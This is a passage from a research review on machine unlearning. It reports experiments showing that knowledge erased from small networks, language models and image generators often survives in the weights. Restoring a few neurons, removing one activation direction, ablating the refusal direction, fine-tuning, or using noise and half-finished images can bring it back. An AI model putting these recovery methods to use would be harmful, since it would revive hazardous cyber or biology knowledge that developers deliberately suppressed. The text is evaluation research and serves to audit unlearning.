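If the clause is complete, the result is 0 and the neuron adds nothing to the total. If only x₁₀ and x₆ are on, the result is 2. A second-layer weight of −1/2 then subtracts 1 from the total, which exactly cancels the false alarm. Other negative neurons, with the +2 on a different variable, cancel false alarms in which x₁₀ is off.

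### Erasing a clause

Kodama and colleagues used three methods to erase the target clause: gradient ascent, subtracting a task vector, and distillation on data without the target. They tuned each method on one configuration, with four clauses of four variables and one clause to erase. They chose settings that made the network miss every test example of the target clause while recognising as many examples of the other clauses as possible. They then used the same settings in 13 configurations, with four to eight clauses and 16 to 64 variables, so the network is certain to have started out missing every target example only in the configuration used for tuning.

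Cosine distance measures how much the direction of the weights changed after erasure. It is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. After gradient ascent, the average distance was 0.000 for positive neurons and 0.002 for negative ones. After task-vector erasure, it was 0.004 and 0.017. Both methods left the code for the erased clause almost unchanged. After distillation, the distances were 1.013 and 0.989.

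A single neuron is enough to show how a network can stop recognising a clause while its code barely changes. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of four variables and a bias of −3 responds only when all four are on. If every weight is lowered to 0.7, the weighted inputs sum to at most 2.8, which is too little to overcome the bias, so the neuron never responds. The weights still point in the same direction as before, so the cosine distance between the old and new weights is 0. Raising each weight by just over 0.05 makes the neuron recognise the clause again, and only the complete clause. Starting from weights of 0, each would have to rise by more than 0.75. The knowledge is suppressed in the sense used earlier, because recovering it takes a fifteenth of the change needed to teach it.

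The tuning probably contributed to the tiny distances, because it favoured the edit that did least harm to the other clauses. A harsher run of gradient ascent might have moved the code further.

A distance near 1 is harder to interpret than a distance near 0. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained a network on a similar formula to an accuracy of 0.978. They then kept only a quarter of its first-layer weights, reset these to their starting values and retrained them, which gave an accuracy of 0.963. The two networks used completely different codes for the same formula. A distilled network could therefore keep the target clause and still be at a distance of about 1 from the original, so the distance alone does not show that the clause is gone.

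### How fast the clause comes back

The researchers next fine-tuned the erased networks on one of three kinds of data: examples of the target clause, a mixture covering every clause, or examples of the other clauses only. They counted the steps (which they also call epochs) each network took to recognise 80% of target examples, and stopped after 60. The table gives the median number of steps, with the share of runs that never reached 80% in brackets. In the last column, some clauses shared variables.

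| Erasure method | Fine-tuning data | Separate variables | Shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Target | 7 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| Gradient ascent | Mixed | 9 (0%) | 8 (0%) |
| Gradient ascent | Unrelated | 37 (54%) | 25 (17%) |
| Task vector | Target | 10 (0%) | 5 (0%) |
| Task vector | Mixed | 10 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| Task vector | Unrelated | 14 (17%) | 6 (0%) |
| Distillation | Target | 17 (0%) | 14 (0%) |
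| Distillation | Mixed | none (100%) | none (100%) |
| Distillation | Unrelated | none (100%) | 59 (94%) |

The figure of 37 steps must describe only the successful runs, since more than half of the runs in that row failed.

The distilled network is the closest thing here to a clean reference model, because it started from random weights and its training data left out the target. It needed 17 steps to learn the clause from target examples, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after task-vector erasure. The difference was larger on the mixed data, which include the target clause. No distilled network reached 80% on them within 60 steps, but the other two methods' networks did so in about 10, so those networks can hardly have been learning the clause for the first time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Kodama and colleagues suspect that the distilled network's new code left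 little room for another clause. A network trained from scratch without the target would have been a better reference.

The researchers were most surprised that erased knowledge returned after training on unrelated data. They had set out to reproduce an effect that others had seen in much larger models. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes erased concepts resurfacing in image generators after further training. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), George and colleagues then found that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts brought erased concepts back with every erasure method they examined. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same effect in language models and attributes it to shared syntax.

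The effect is possible in the small networks because the unrelated examples sometimes turn on the target's variables. During training, a first-layer weight changes in proportion to the input on its connection, so if the unrelated examples never turned on a target variable, the target's first-layer weights would stay exactly where the erasure left them. But every example has at least one more variable on than a clause needs. With four separate clauses of four variables each, an example that satisfies one of the other clauses has 12 variables left over, four of them from the target. A single extra variable, picked at random, therefore belongs to the target a third of the time.

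The "unrelated" data therefore use the target's weights quite often, and even more often when clauses share variables, which fits the higher recovery rates in the last column. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They predict that an edit will survive fine-tuning on retained data if the edit changes weights that those data hardly use.

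### Does the network recognise the clause again?

Reaching 80% means that the network outputs "yes" for 80% of examples in which the target clause is complete. A network that output "yes" for everything would score 100%. The right answer to every example of an unrelated clause is also "yes", so if the fine-tuning data contained only such examples, fine-tuning could have made the network more likely to output "yes" in general. Kodama and colleagues measured how often the networks output "yes" when no clause was complete, but they do not report the results.

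The distilled networks went through the same fine-tuning on unrelated data and almost never reached 80%, so the data did not make every network output "yes". But an edited network may have been just below its threshold on target examples, in which case a small general push toward "yes" would have been enough to cross it.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) ran the missing test on another kind of small network, which compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They gave two features, A and B, opposite directions in the compressed space. They then trained the network to keep its output for B near zero, while holding the compression step fixed. Finally, they restored one number, the bias of B's output, to its value before this training.

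The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Across 100 networks, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Restoring the bias therefore recovered part of the network's ability to recognize B. B had still been raising its own score under the changed bias, but that bias kept the score below zero, where the output step discards it.

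Another repair replaced B's hidden score with its absolute value. On inputs that contained B, the average squared error was 0.229, almost as good as the 0.223 from restoring the bias. Yet the AUROC was 0.159, much worse than guessing, because A pushes the score further below zero than B does and so produces a larger absolute value. A tester who looked only at inputs with B would have counted both repairs as successes. The 80% threshold in the logic experiments is also applied only to inputs with the target clause, so it has the same weakness.

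### Which way the weights move

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why training on unrelated data restores erased knowledge. The erasure may be so shallow that almost any small disturbance undoes it. Or, because the clauses share parts of the network, training on the other clauses may move the weights back towards their original values.

To choose between them, they compared d₀, the difference between the original weights and the erased ones, with d_f, the change in weights during fine-tuning, for every neuron and clause. They split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part at right angles to it, then divided the length of the parallel part by the length of d_f.

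Take the neuron from before, whose weights fell from 1 to 0.7, and suppose that fine-tuning moves them to (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7). Measured from the erased weights,

d₀ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and d_f = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0).

The part of d_f parallel to d₀ is (0.075, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075), with length 0.15. The remainder is (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, −0.075), with length about 0.087. The length of d_f is about 0.173, so the parallel fraction is 0.15/0.173, or about 0.87. The weights now add up to 3.1, enough for the neuron to respond to the complete clause.

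In the real networks, the fraction was close to 1. After task-vector erasure and fine-tuning on unrelated data, it averaged 0.99 for the target clause in negative neurons and 1.00 in positive ones. Kodama and colleagues conclude that random drift does not explain recovery well and that the results favour the second explanation.

They are right about random drift. The vectors have only four to eight numbers each, so even a random movement has a sizeable parallel part. But that part averages about 0.42 of the whole with four numbers and 0.29 with eight, far below what they measured.

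The evidence that the weights return to their old values is weaker, because the parallel fraction doesn't distinguish movement toward those values from movement away from them. If fine-tuning had moved the example neuron to (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7), further from its original values, the fraction would still be 0.87. A signed measure would show that the first movement undoes 25% of the erasure and that this one adds another 25%. Neither the main results nor the appendix gives a signed figure.

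The high values also have a more ordinary cause. Every example of the target clause has all of the clause's variables on, so erasure with these examples changes a neuron's weights for that clause by the same amount, along the line (1, 1, 1, 1). Further training on target examples can only move the weights forwards or backwards along that line. The parallel fraction must therefore be about 1, and Kodama and colleagues report averages between 0.99 and 1.00 in this condition. Unrelated examples turn on each of the target's variables by chance about equally often, so over 10,000 examples the weights again tend to shift together. This gives a fraction near 1 whether the weights rise or fall.

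The control clauses, which nobody tried to erase, support the same conclusion, because fine-tuning changed them in much the same way as the target. Their parallel fractions were 0.98 with task vectors and 0.99 with unrelated data, nearly identical to the target's, and their weights moved almost as far.

The gradient ascent results in the appendix give a partial answer. When the researchers fine-tuned on the whole original dataset, the fractions were 0.98 and 0.90 for the target but only 0.73 and 0.75 for the controls. With unrelated data and shared variables, they were 0.98 for the target and 0.77 and 0.83 for the controls. The target's weights stand out in these conditions, although the values for the controls vary widely. With unrelated data and separate variables, the gap disappears again (0.98 and 0.99 against 0.96 and 0.99). In that condition, 54% of runs never recovered, so a fraction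 near 1 does not even show whether a network regained the clause.

A simpler account fits most of these numbers. Gradient ascent lowers the network's score on examples whose right answer is "yes". Training on other "yes" examples raises scores back up, and it raises the target's weights whenever one of the target's variables is on. These examples contain no information about which variables make up the target clause, so they can restore recognition only if the weights still hold that grouping. Recovery would therefore be evidence of suppression even without a special pull back to the old code. Signed movements and the unreported false alarms would show whether this is what happened.

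### Training that weakens a hidden feature

Training on other material does not always help a suppressed concept return. Samanta and colleagues took networks in which they had already suppressed B, let the compression step change, and trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's vector in the compressed space fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When B was always absent from the input during the same training, the length stayed at exactly 0.2, because training cannot change a weight that receives no input.

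B was unrelated to the other features, so training shrank its contribution to the shared space, which only interfered with their reconstruction. In the logic networks, however, training on unrelated examples often revived the target. The two kinds of network differ in too many ways to say which result a developer should expect when an unlearned model is trained further.

Even the weakened feature was not completely gone. A linear probe on the compressed vector did hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees reached 0.718, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. Adding a little noise to the vector lowered the tree classifier's AUROC to 0.506. The remaining trace was faint and fragile, and an inspector with only a linear probe would have reported that the feature was absent.

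### What carries over to large models

Testing a network's outputs cannot establish that a concept has been removed, even if the test covers every possible input, because the weights may still encode the concept. The neuron with weights of 0.7 still encodes its concept, but a tester who tried all 16 possible inputs would never get a response. The argument does not depend on the network's size, and a large model has far more places where something similar could happen.

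Larger networks can also recover forgotten knowledge when trained on unrelated data. *From Dormant to Deleted* examined image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. Fine-tuning on the retained images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%, whereas a model retrained without the forgotten images, which is a better reference than the small-network experiments had, stayed at 50%. The effect is therefore not limited to logical formulas, though the classifiers' weights may not move as they do in the small networks.

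The seven steps that recovery took in a network with 16 inputs cannot be used to estimate how hard it would be to recover virology from a language model. The clauses are also much tidier than real concepts. A clause is either complete or not, and its boundary is known exactly, while Kodama and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts often have blurred boundaries and can be partly present.

Depth is the greatest obstacle to reading a large model in this way. In these small networks, a first-layer weight has a meaning because its input does. In a language model, most layers read from a residual stream whose individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, and they pass their results on to dozens of further layers. Adler and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open challenge. Bebchuk and Shavit, who work with the same framework, compare their results to those of the cancer researcher Judah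 Folkman, who had cured tumours in laboratory mice but did not claim that the same would work in patients.

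## What remains inside large models after unlearning?

Anyone who has a large language model's checkpoints from before and after unlearning can find out what the edit changed, undo part of it, and test whether the answers come back. They can do this even though nobody can read such a model weight by weight, the way researchers read the small logic networks.

Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark in 2024 and argued that an unlearned model would be safer even if a user tricked it into ignoring its restrictions, because it would lack the dangerous knowledge. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested public checkpoints that developers had unlearned on the benchmark's cybersecurity material, and came to doubt this argument for most of the methods they tested. Most of the detailed figures come from a Chinese press report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

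### Letters and full answers

In the usual WMDP test, the tester records which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. A model that knows the answer must still match it to one of the options, keep track of that option's letter and produce the letter. An edit that breaks any of these steps can lower accuracy to about 25%, which is roughly what a model scores if it always answers "A", whatever it knows.

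The alternative is to leave out the letters and compare the probabilities of the answers themselves. If an answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, its log-probability after a question x is

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Testers often divide this by T, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, and count the answer with the highest value as the model's choice, so only the order of the values matters. Suppose the original model gives "Windhoek" a probability of 0.6 as Brandvold's birthplace and "Cape Town" 0.1, and unlearning lowers both a thousandfold. The model will now almost never write "Windhoek", but "Windhoek" is still six times as probable as "Cape Town".

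Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, showed that multiple-choice answers can greatly understate the knowledge in a model that has not undergone unlearning. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features for harm and refusal had reduced the model's attention to the correct option, and weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

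Some of the 23 unlearned models in the cybersecurity study scored close to 25% when graded by answer letter, according to 凤凰网. When the researchers compared full answers instead, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's earlier correct answers include lucky guesses, which it can repeat after losing everything it knew. Suppose it originally answered 45% of the questions correctly. After complete removal, it would still get about 25% right by guessing. If it guesses by fixed habits, such as preferring the longest answer, it will have gotten all of these right before too. It would then keep 56% of its original correct answers (25 out of 45), which is already "most". If it had originally scored 80%, it would keep only 31%. Comparison with a clean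 reference model would settle this, but WMDP has none. Changing the unlearned models and observing the effects gives better evidence.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

凤凰网 describes two mechanisms. In the first, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger, disrupting the model's internal computation whenever it appears. The methods that look most successful on the letter test work this way. The description fits RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text.

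In the second pattern, the model seems to reach the answer partway through its layers, and the layers near the output then suppress it. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, its variant SimNPO, and TAR all produced this pattern. They made a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active in the case of TAR. This is a blunt way to block an answer, because a neuron that responds in much the same way to all text carries little information about which answer to a particular question is right.

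The researchers then reversed parts of the edits. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. In models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the activations on cybersecurity questions had all shifted in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

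Removing a single direction gives more convincing evidence that the knowledge remained than transplanting parts of the original model, because anything copied from that model may bring knowledge with it. A few dozen neurons have several hundred thousand weights between them, and activations recorded while the original model reads a question may already reflect the answer. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the same transplant into a model that never had the knowledge. The removed direction is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the right choice for each one, and the unlearned model must already have held the information.

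Ordinary facts take more effort to erase. In the companion study by Shone and Dunlap, the model lost 15 of the 18 test facts only after the researchers had changed between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. If restoring a few dozen neurons partly undoes an edit that covers a whole subject, the edit probably didn't erase the facts one by one.

In one test, researchers disabled neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. A model that has lost a single fact may often give a plausible answer based on whatever else it knows. A refusal or gibberish would be more suspicious.

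### Vectors that survive the edit

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, which first appeared in 2024, looked for knowledge that remained after unlearning in the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. The researchers interpreted each vector w with a vocabulary projection, which scores tokens as the J-lens does but without the matrix J. A vector whose top tokens were "Brandvold", "Windhoek" and the titles of her novels would be a good candidate for a trace of the model's knowledge about her.

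*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* reports that the unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. An edit elsewhere in the network can bring a neuron's activation close to zero on prompts about Brandvold, so that "Windhoek" disappears from the output even though w is unchanged. If something raises the activation again, the vector affects the output again. In the same study, ablating the vectors directly made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

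A surviving vector of this kind is good evidence that the knowledge remains, even without a clean reference model, because a model that wasn't trained on text about Brandvold would be unlikely to group her name, birthplace and book titles together. But the search works best for concepts that a single neuron expresses clearly in words. If a fact is spread across 200 neurons, each with only a broad theme such as southern Africa, there may be no such vector to check.

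*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) turns this kind of inspection into an unlearning method, PISCES. It splits neurons' vectors into interpretable features, automatically identifies those associated with the target concept, and deletes them from the weights. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this reduced accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7%. The models forgot only slightly more than they did with the leading alternatives, but the edits were up to 31% more specific and up to 38% more robust. Deleting the stored vectors instead of silencing them seems the right approach. However, an inspector would need a different tool to check the result, because PISCES deletes the same features that its own tool can find.

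### Which words the model relies on

Zhang and colleagues, who traced the collapse of general ability to methods that penalise every token, also studied how unlearning changes a model's use of the prompt. Their tool, unPact, removes one token at a time and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. The contribution of token xᵢ to answer y is

C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y),

where LP is the average log-probability per token of the answer after the prompt x. If removing "Brandvold" from a question lowers this value for "Windhoek" from −0.1 to −5, her name contributes 4.9. The tokens with the largest contributions are the ones that the model focuses on.

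Researchers applied six unlearning methods to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often a model kept its earlier focus after unlearning, averaged over the methods.

| Questions about | Model still answers correctly | Model no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| Biology (WMDP) | 24.3% | 18.0% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that unlearning seems to work by disrupting the model's focus on keywords. They recovered some answers by pointing to those words in the prompt.

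We cannot tell from the table alone whether the drop in contributions caused the changed answers or resulted from them. unPact measures contributions to whatever answer the model gives, and a model that now answers "Cape Town" will rely on different words from one that answers "Windhoek". Some of the drop would therefore appear even if the edit had worked in a different way. Measuring contributions to the same correct answer in both models would avoid this problem. The difference on WMDP is also small, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format.

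### Six unlearned versions of Llama 3

A 2026 experiment with more controls compared six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP's biology material with a different method. The original model answered 73.2% of the biology questions correctly.

The models could have retained the knowledge but learned to refuse to answer. Only one version, unlearned with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, allowed a clean test of this. Removing the direction that controls refusal cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not recover, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Something other than refusal suppresses the knowledge, at least in that model.

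Removing a direction linked to the unlearned subject had a much larger effect:

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After removing the direction | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

IDK-AP trains the model to say that it does not know. Removing random directions, or a control direction built the same way, produced no significant recovery. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed flat, so the gain was specific to biology. The figures are the best from several settings, which inflates them somewhat, but luck is unlikely to explain gains of more than 20 points. The two remaining methods, GradDiff and NPO-ILU, showed no confirmed recovery.

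In the two RMU versions, only 40–47% of the answers that changed from wrong to correct came with written reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the chosen option or did not support it. However, contradictions also appeared in 30–37% of the answers that these models got right throughout, compared with about 7% in the original model, so unlearning had caused much of the incoherence. The version unlearned with negative preference optimisation wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, which makes its 64% hard to interpret. These samples were small, but they show that a multiple-choice score can overstate how much knowledge has returned, as well as miss knowledge that is still there.

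General scores are also a useful control. When the researcher fine-tuned the GradDiff version on school mathematics, its biology score rose by 27.7 points and its general MMLU score rose by 29.8. The training had probably repaired a badly damaged model, but the biology score alone would have suggested that hidden biology knowledge had returned.

### Image generators

Most current evidence on image generators concerns diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over perhaps 50 steps. At each step, a denoising network predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the model removes a little of it. The prompt steers these predictions through cross-attention layers, which connect its words to regions of the picture.

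*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit can stop a model from drawing something, such as a golf ball. In guidance-based avoidance, the network can still draw golf balls, but the prompt now steers it elsewhere. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the network towards golf balls, but it has become unlikely to produce one and draws something similar instead. Guidance-based avoidance is a form of suppression. Destruction-based removal comes closer to removing the knowledge, but the weights can still hold some information about golf balls even when the network is unlikely to draw one.

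They erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. UCE and RECE rewrite cross-attention weights with a formula, and ESD-x fine-tunes them. ESD-u fine-tunes the denoising network more broadly. STEREO searches for inputs that revive the concept and trains against them. The other two are gradient ascent and task vectors. A classifier then checked how often the erased concept appeared in the pictures:

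| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Half-finished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
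| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The "optimised input" comes from textual inversion, which searches for a text vector that makes the model draw the concept. For the "half-finished picture", the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model did the rest. In the noise test, the researchers added random noise after every step so that generation could leave its usual path. The last column shows how often the model could still draw other things.

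All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts, but the other tests show differences between them. Lu and colleagues class UCE and the two ESD methods as avoidance, and gradient ascent as destruction. Task vectors and STEREO fit these categories less well. The model edited with task vectors resisted the optimised inputs but could still fill in the missing part of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The noise test made models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO generate a church again, after two kinds of optimised attack had failed to do so.

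Another test compared the images generated as the edits grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, prompts for the erased concept tended to produce images of one neighbouring concept. With the ESD methods, they produced a varied mixture, much like the output with no prompt. This fits the proposed distinction, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute.

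None of the tests included a clean reference model, one that never had the concept, which matters a great deal for some of them. Researchers originally developed textual inversion to teach image generators new concepts from a few pictures, so it might succeed even on a clean model. A half-finished picture from the original model already contains part of the answer. The noise test supplies no such hint, but the researchers ran it several times and kept the picture that most resembled the target, which would also raise a clean model's score.

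Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that added noise makes the probability of recovering the concept greater than zero. This is little evidence that the concept remains in the model, because random noise gives almost any picture a tiny chance of appearing, even in a model that never saw the concept. The evidence has to come from the measured recovery rates.

Comparing the methods is more informative than looking at any single rate, because all the edited models started from the same original. The rate was 71.2% for UCE and 0.6% for gradient ascent, so the two edits changed the network in very different ways. But the gradient ascent model also drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Gradient ascent may seem more thorough partly because it damaged the model in general, which would make any concept harder to bring back.

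### Erasure designed around an audit

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, use the half-finished picture as their main audit. They found that even methods which resist adversarial prompts fail it. They attribute this to the fact that most methods edit the text encoder or the cross-attention weights that carry the prompt into the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cross-attention weights make up only 2.23% of the denoising network. Changing them breaks the link between the words and the concept, but the rest of the network can still draw the concept.

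AVCE therefore edits both routes. It first searches around the concept's text vector for other vectors that revive the concept, and combines them into a single worst-case vector. It applies a formula to this vector to rewrite the cross-attention weights. It then uses a second formula to weaken the concept in the self-attention layers, which pass visual information between parts of the picture and receive no text directly. Finally, it fine-tunes both sets of weights, with extra terms in the training objective that penalise signs of the concept in either route.

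The formula for self-attention shows how far an edit can go towards passing an audit without removing anything. For one concept with a visual direction v of length 1, it replaces the weight matrix W with

W* = W(I + κvvᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and κ sets the strength. This divides the response along v by 1 + κ and leaves every direction at right angles to v alone. With κ = 9, a tenth of the response remains. Anyone who knew v and κ could multiply W* by (I + κvvᵀ) and get the original weights back exactly. Whatever AVCE removes for good, it must remove in the other steps.

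In tests on three image generators, AVCE cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.92 and improved audit scores by a factor of 3.84 compared with the strongest alternative. These gains are large, and editing the visual route clearly addresses a weakness that earlier methods left open. But Deng and colleagues use the audit's signal in the erasure procedure as well as in the evaluation, so training may have fitted the model to this particular test. A good audit score is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it would be for a method developed without the audit. The text attacks are also only partly independent of the method, because its first stage searches for similar inputs.

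### When an inspector finds nothing

Some of the language-model experiments show fairly conclusively that knowledge survived, because removing one direction brought back many different answers and removing random directions did not. When an experiment fails to bring back answers, the knowledge may be gone, but there are other possible explanations.

Another possibility is that the test itself triggers the suppression. Nine of the 23 cybersecurity models did not rank the right answer first on most of the questions they had once answered correctly. If cybersecurity text disrupts a model's computation, it will do so whether the question ends in a letter or a full answer, so both tests could miss facts that remain in the weights.

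General damage to a model can also hide knowledge without removing it. A model that writes gibberish on every subject may still contain a fact that it can no longer express. The inspector can check for such damage by running the same test on subjects that unlearning should not have affected.

Removing one direction will not undo an edit that suppresses answers along many directions. This could be why GradDiff and NPO-ILU showed no clear recovery.

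Comparing checkpoints will not reveal vectors that the edit left unchanged, so the inspector would have to recognise those from their content, as with the vocabulary projections. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's behaviour and internal representations. These traces can show that someone edited the model, and they are evidence against the claim that it matches a retrained one, but they don't show whether the knowledge survived.

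Auditors miss some hidden behaviours even when the edit to the model created them. 凤凰网 reports a blind test in which Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 fine-tuned models three times each. Every model had a hidden behaviour. Claude identified it in 40% of the audits when it could see only the models' outputs, in 61% with access to the main directions of change, and in 75% when neuron readings were added.

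An inspector can measure how often a tool misses suppressed facts by teaching a copy of the model some invented facts, suppressing them with the same unlearning method and counting how many the tool recovers. A high count would make it less likely that the tool is too weak to find suppressed facts. But facts learned during brief fine-tuning may be stored differently in the model's weights from facts it met many times in pretraining, so a tool that finds the invented facts could still miss those learned in pretraining.

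## Can behavioural tests make up for what inspection cannot show?

A tester can prove that a fact is still in a model without finding it or knowing how the weights encode it. They can fine-tune the model, round its weights or keep questioning it, and see whether the lost answers return. But they have to make sure that the test itself did not supply those answers.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

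Any model can give Ilse Brandvold's birthplace after being trained on it, so a correct answer then does not show that the fact survived unlearning. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the removed facts at random into two groups, fine-tuned the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other.

The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out the second group from the first. The birth years of invented people meet this condition, since knowing a hundred of them does not help anyone guess the next. Brandvold's birthplace and the name of her first school fail it, because knowing one could help someone guess the other. If independent facts return, the fine-tuning cannot have taught them. Unlearning had probably made the model suppress a whole class of answers, and fine-tuning on some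 of them brought back the rest.

Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure and Y the correct answer to a question. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years was correct. The definition applies only to answers that a model could not guess from its other knowledge.

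They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a second term to protect other knowledge, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from four sources:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU questions, grouped so that the two halves covered different subjects
- WMDP questions, after the researchers had filtered out those that shared information
- random birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning

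Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The researchers used ordinary text to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so it could not pass by forgetting only one format. For the three sources the model had learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

### What the 88% measures

People often quote this figure as the share of knowledge that came back, but Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

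(accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining),

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so complete removal would not give a rate of zero. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. Complete removal would then give a recovery rate of about 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Counted from the guessing level, it has regained 81% of the original model's advantage. That is still most of it.

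With the invented birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35% this time. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen these birth years, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, the recovery rate for this retrained model would be just over 31%, so a rate below 35% is close to what removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach the facts by fine-tuning, make some unlearning methods look more thorough than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

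The birth years were the only source for which they tested a model that had never learned the facts. For the other three, a model might work out some answers from general knowledge, for instance by placing an event in the right decade. This is unlikely to explain most of the recovery, because the rate for RMU was also high on the birth years, which a model cannot work out from general knowledge.

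To find out whether the test can detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the weights that had stored the facts stayed the same. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

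A low score after retraining is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's post about the paper, describes a worse case, in which a method that made a model resistant to fine-tuning could hide the knowledge behind a password. The test would then miss knowledge that the weights still held. According to the comment, no such resistance has lasted so far. Deeb and Roger defeated one method designed to resist fine-tuning by trying many learning rates.

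Another commenter asked whether the test is too strict. A model that had lost everything about Harry Potter might keep a gap of the right shape, so that a little training would restore everything. Roger doubted that such a model would be safe, since an attacker could use the gap too. His view fits the definition, because a gap that lets the model answer questions the training did not cover contains information about those answers.

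The test also needs many separate facts that can be divided into two independent halves. The ability to write computer code cannot be divided this way, so the test does not apply to skills.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which they call quantisation. In a simple version, they replace each weight w in a group with

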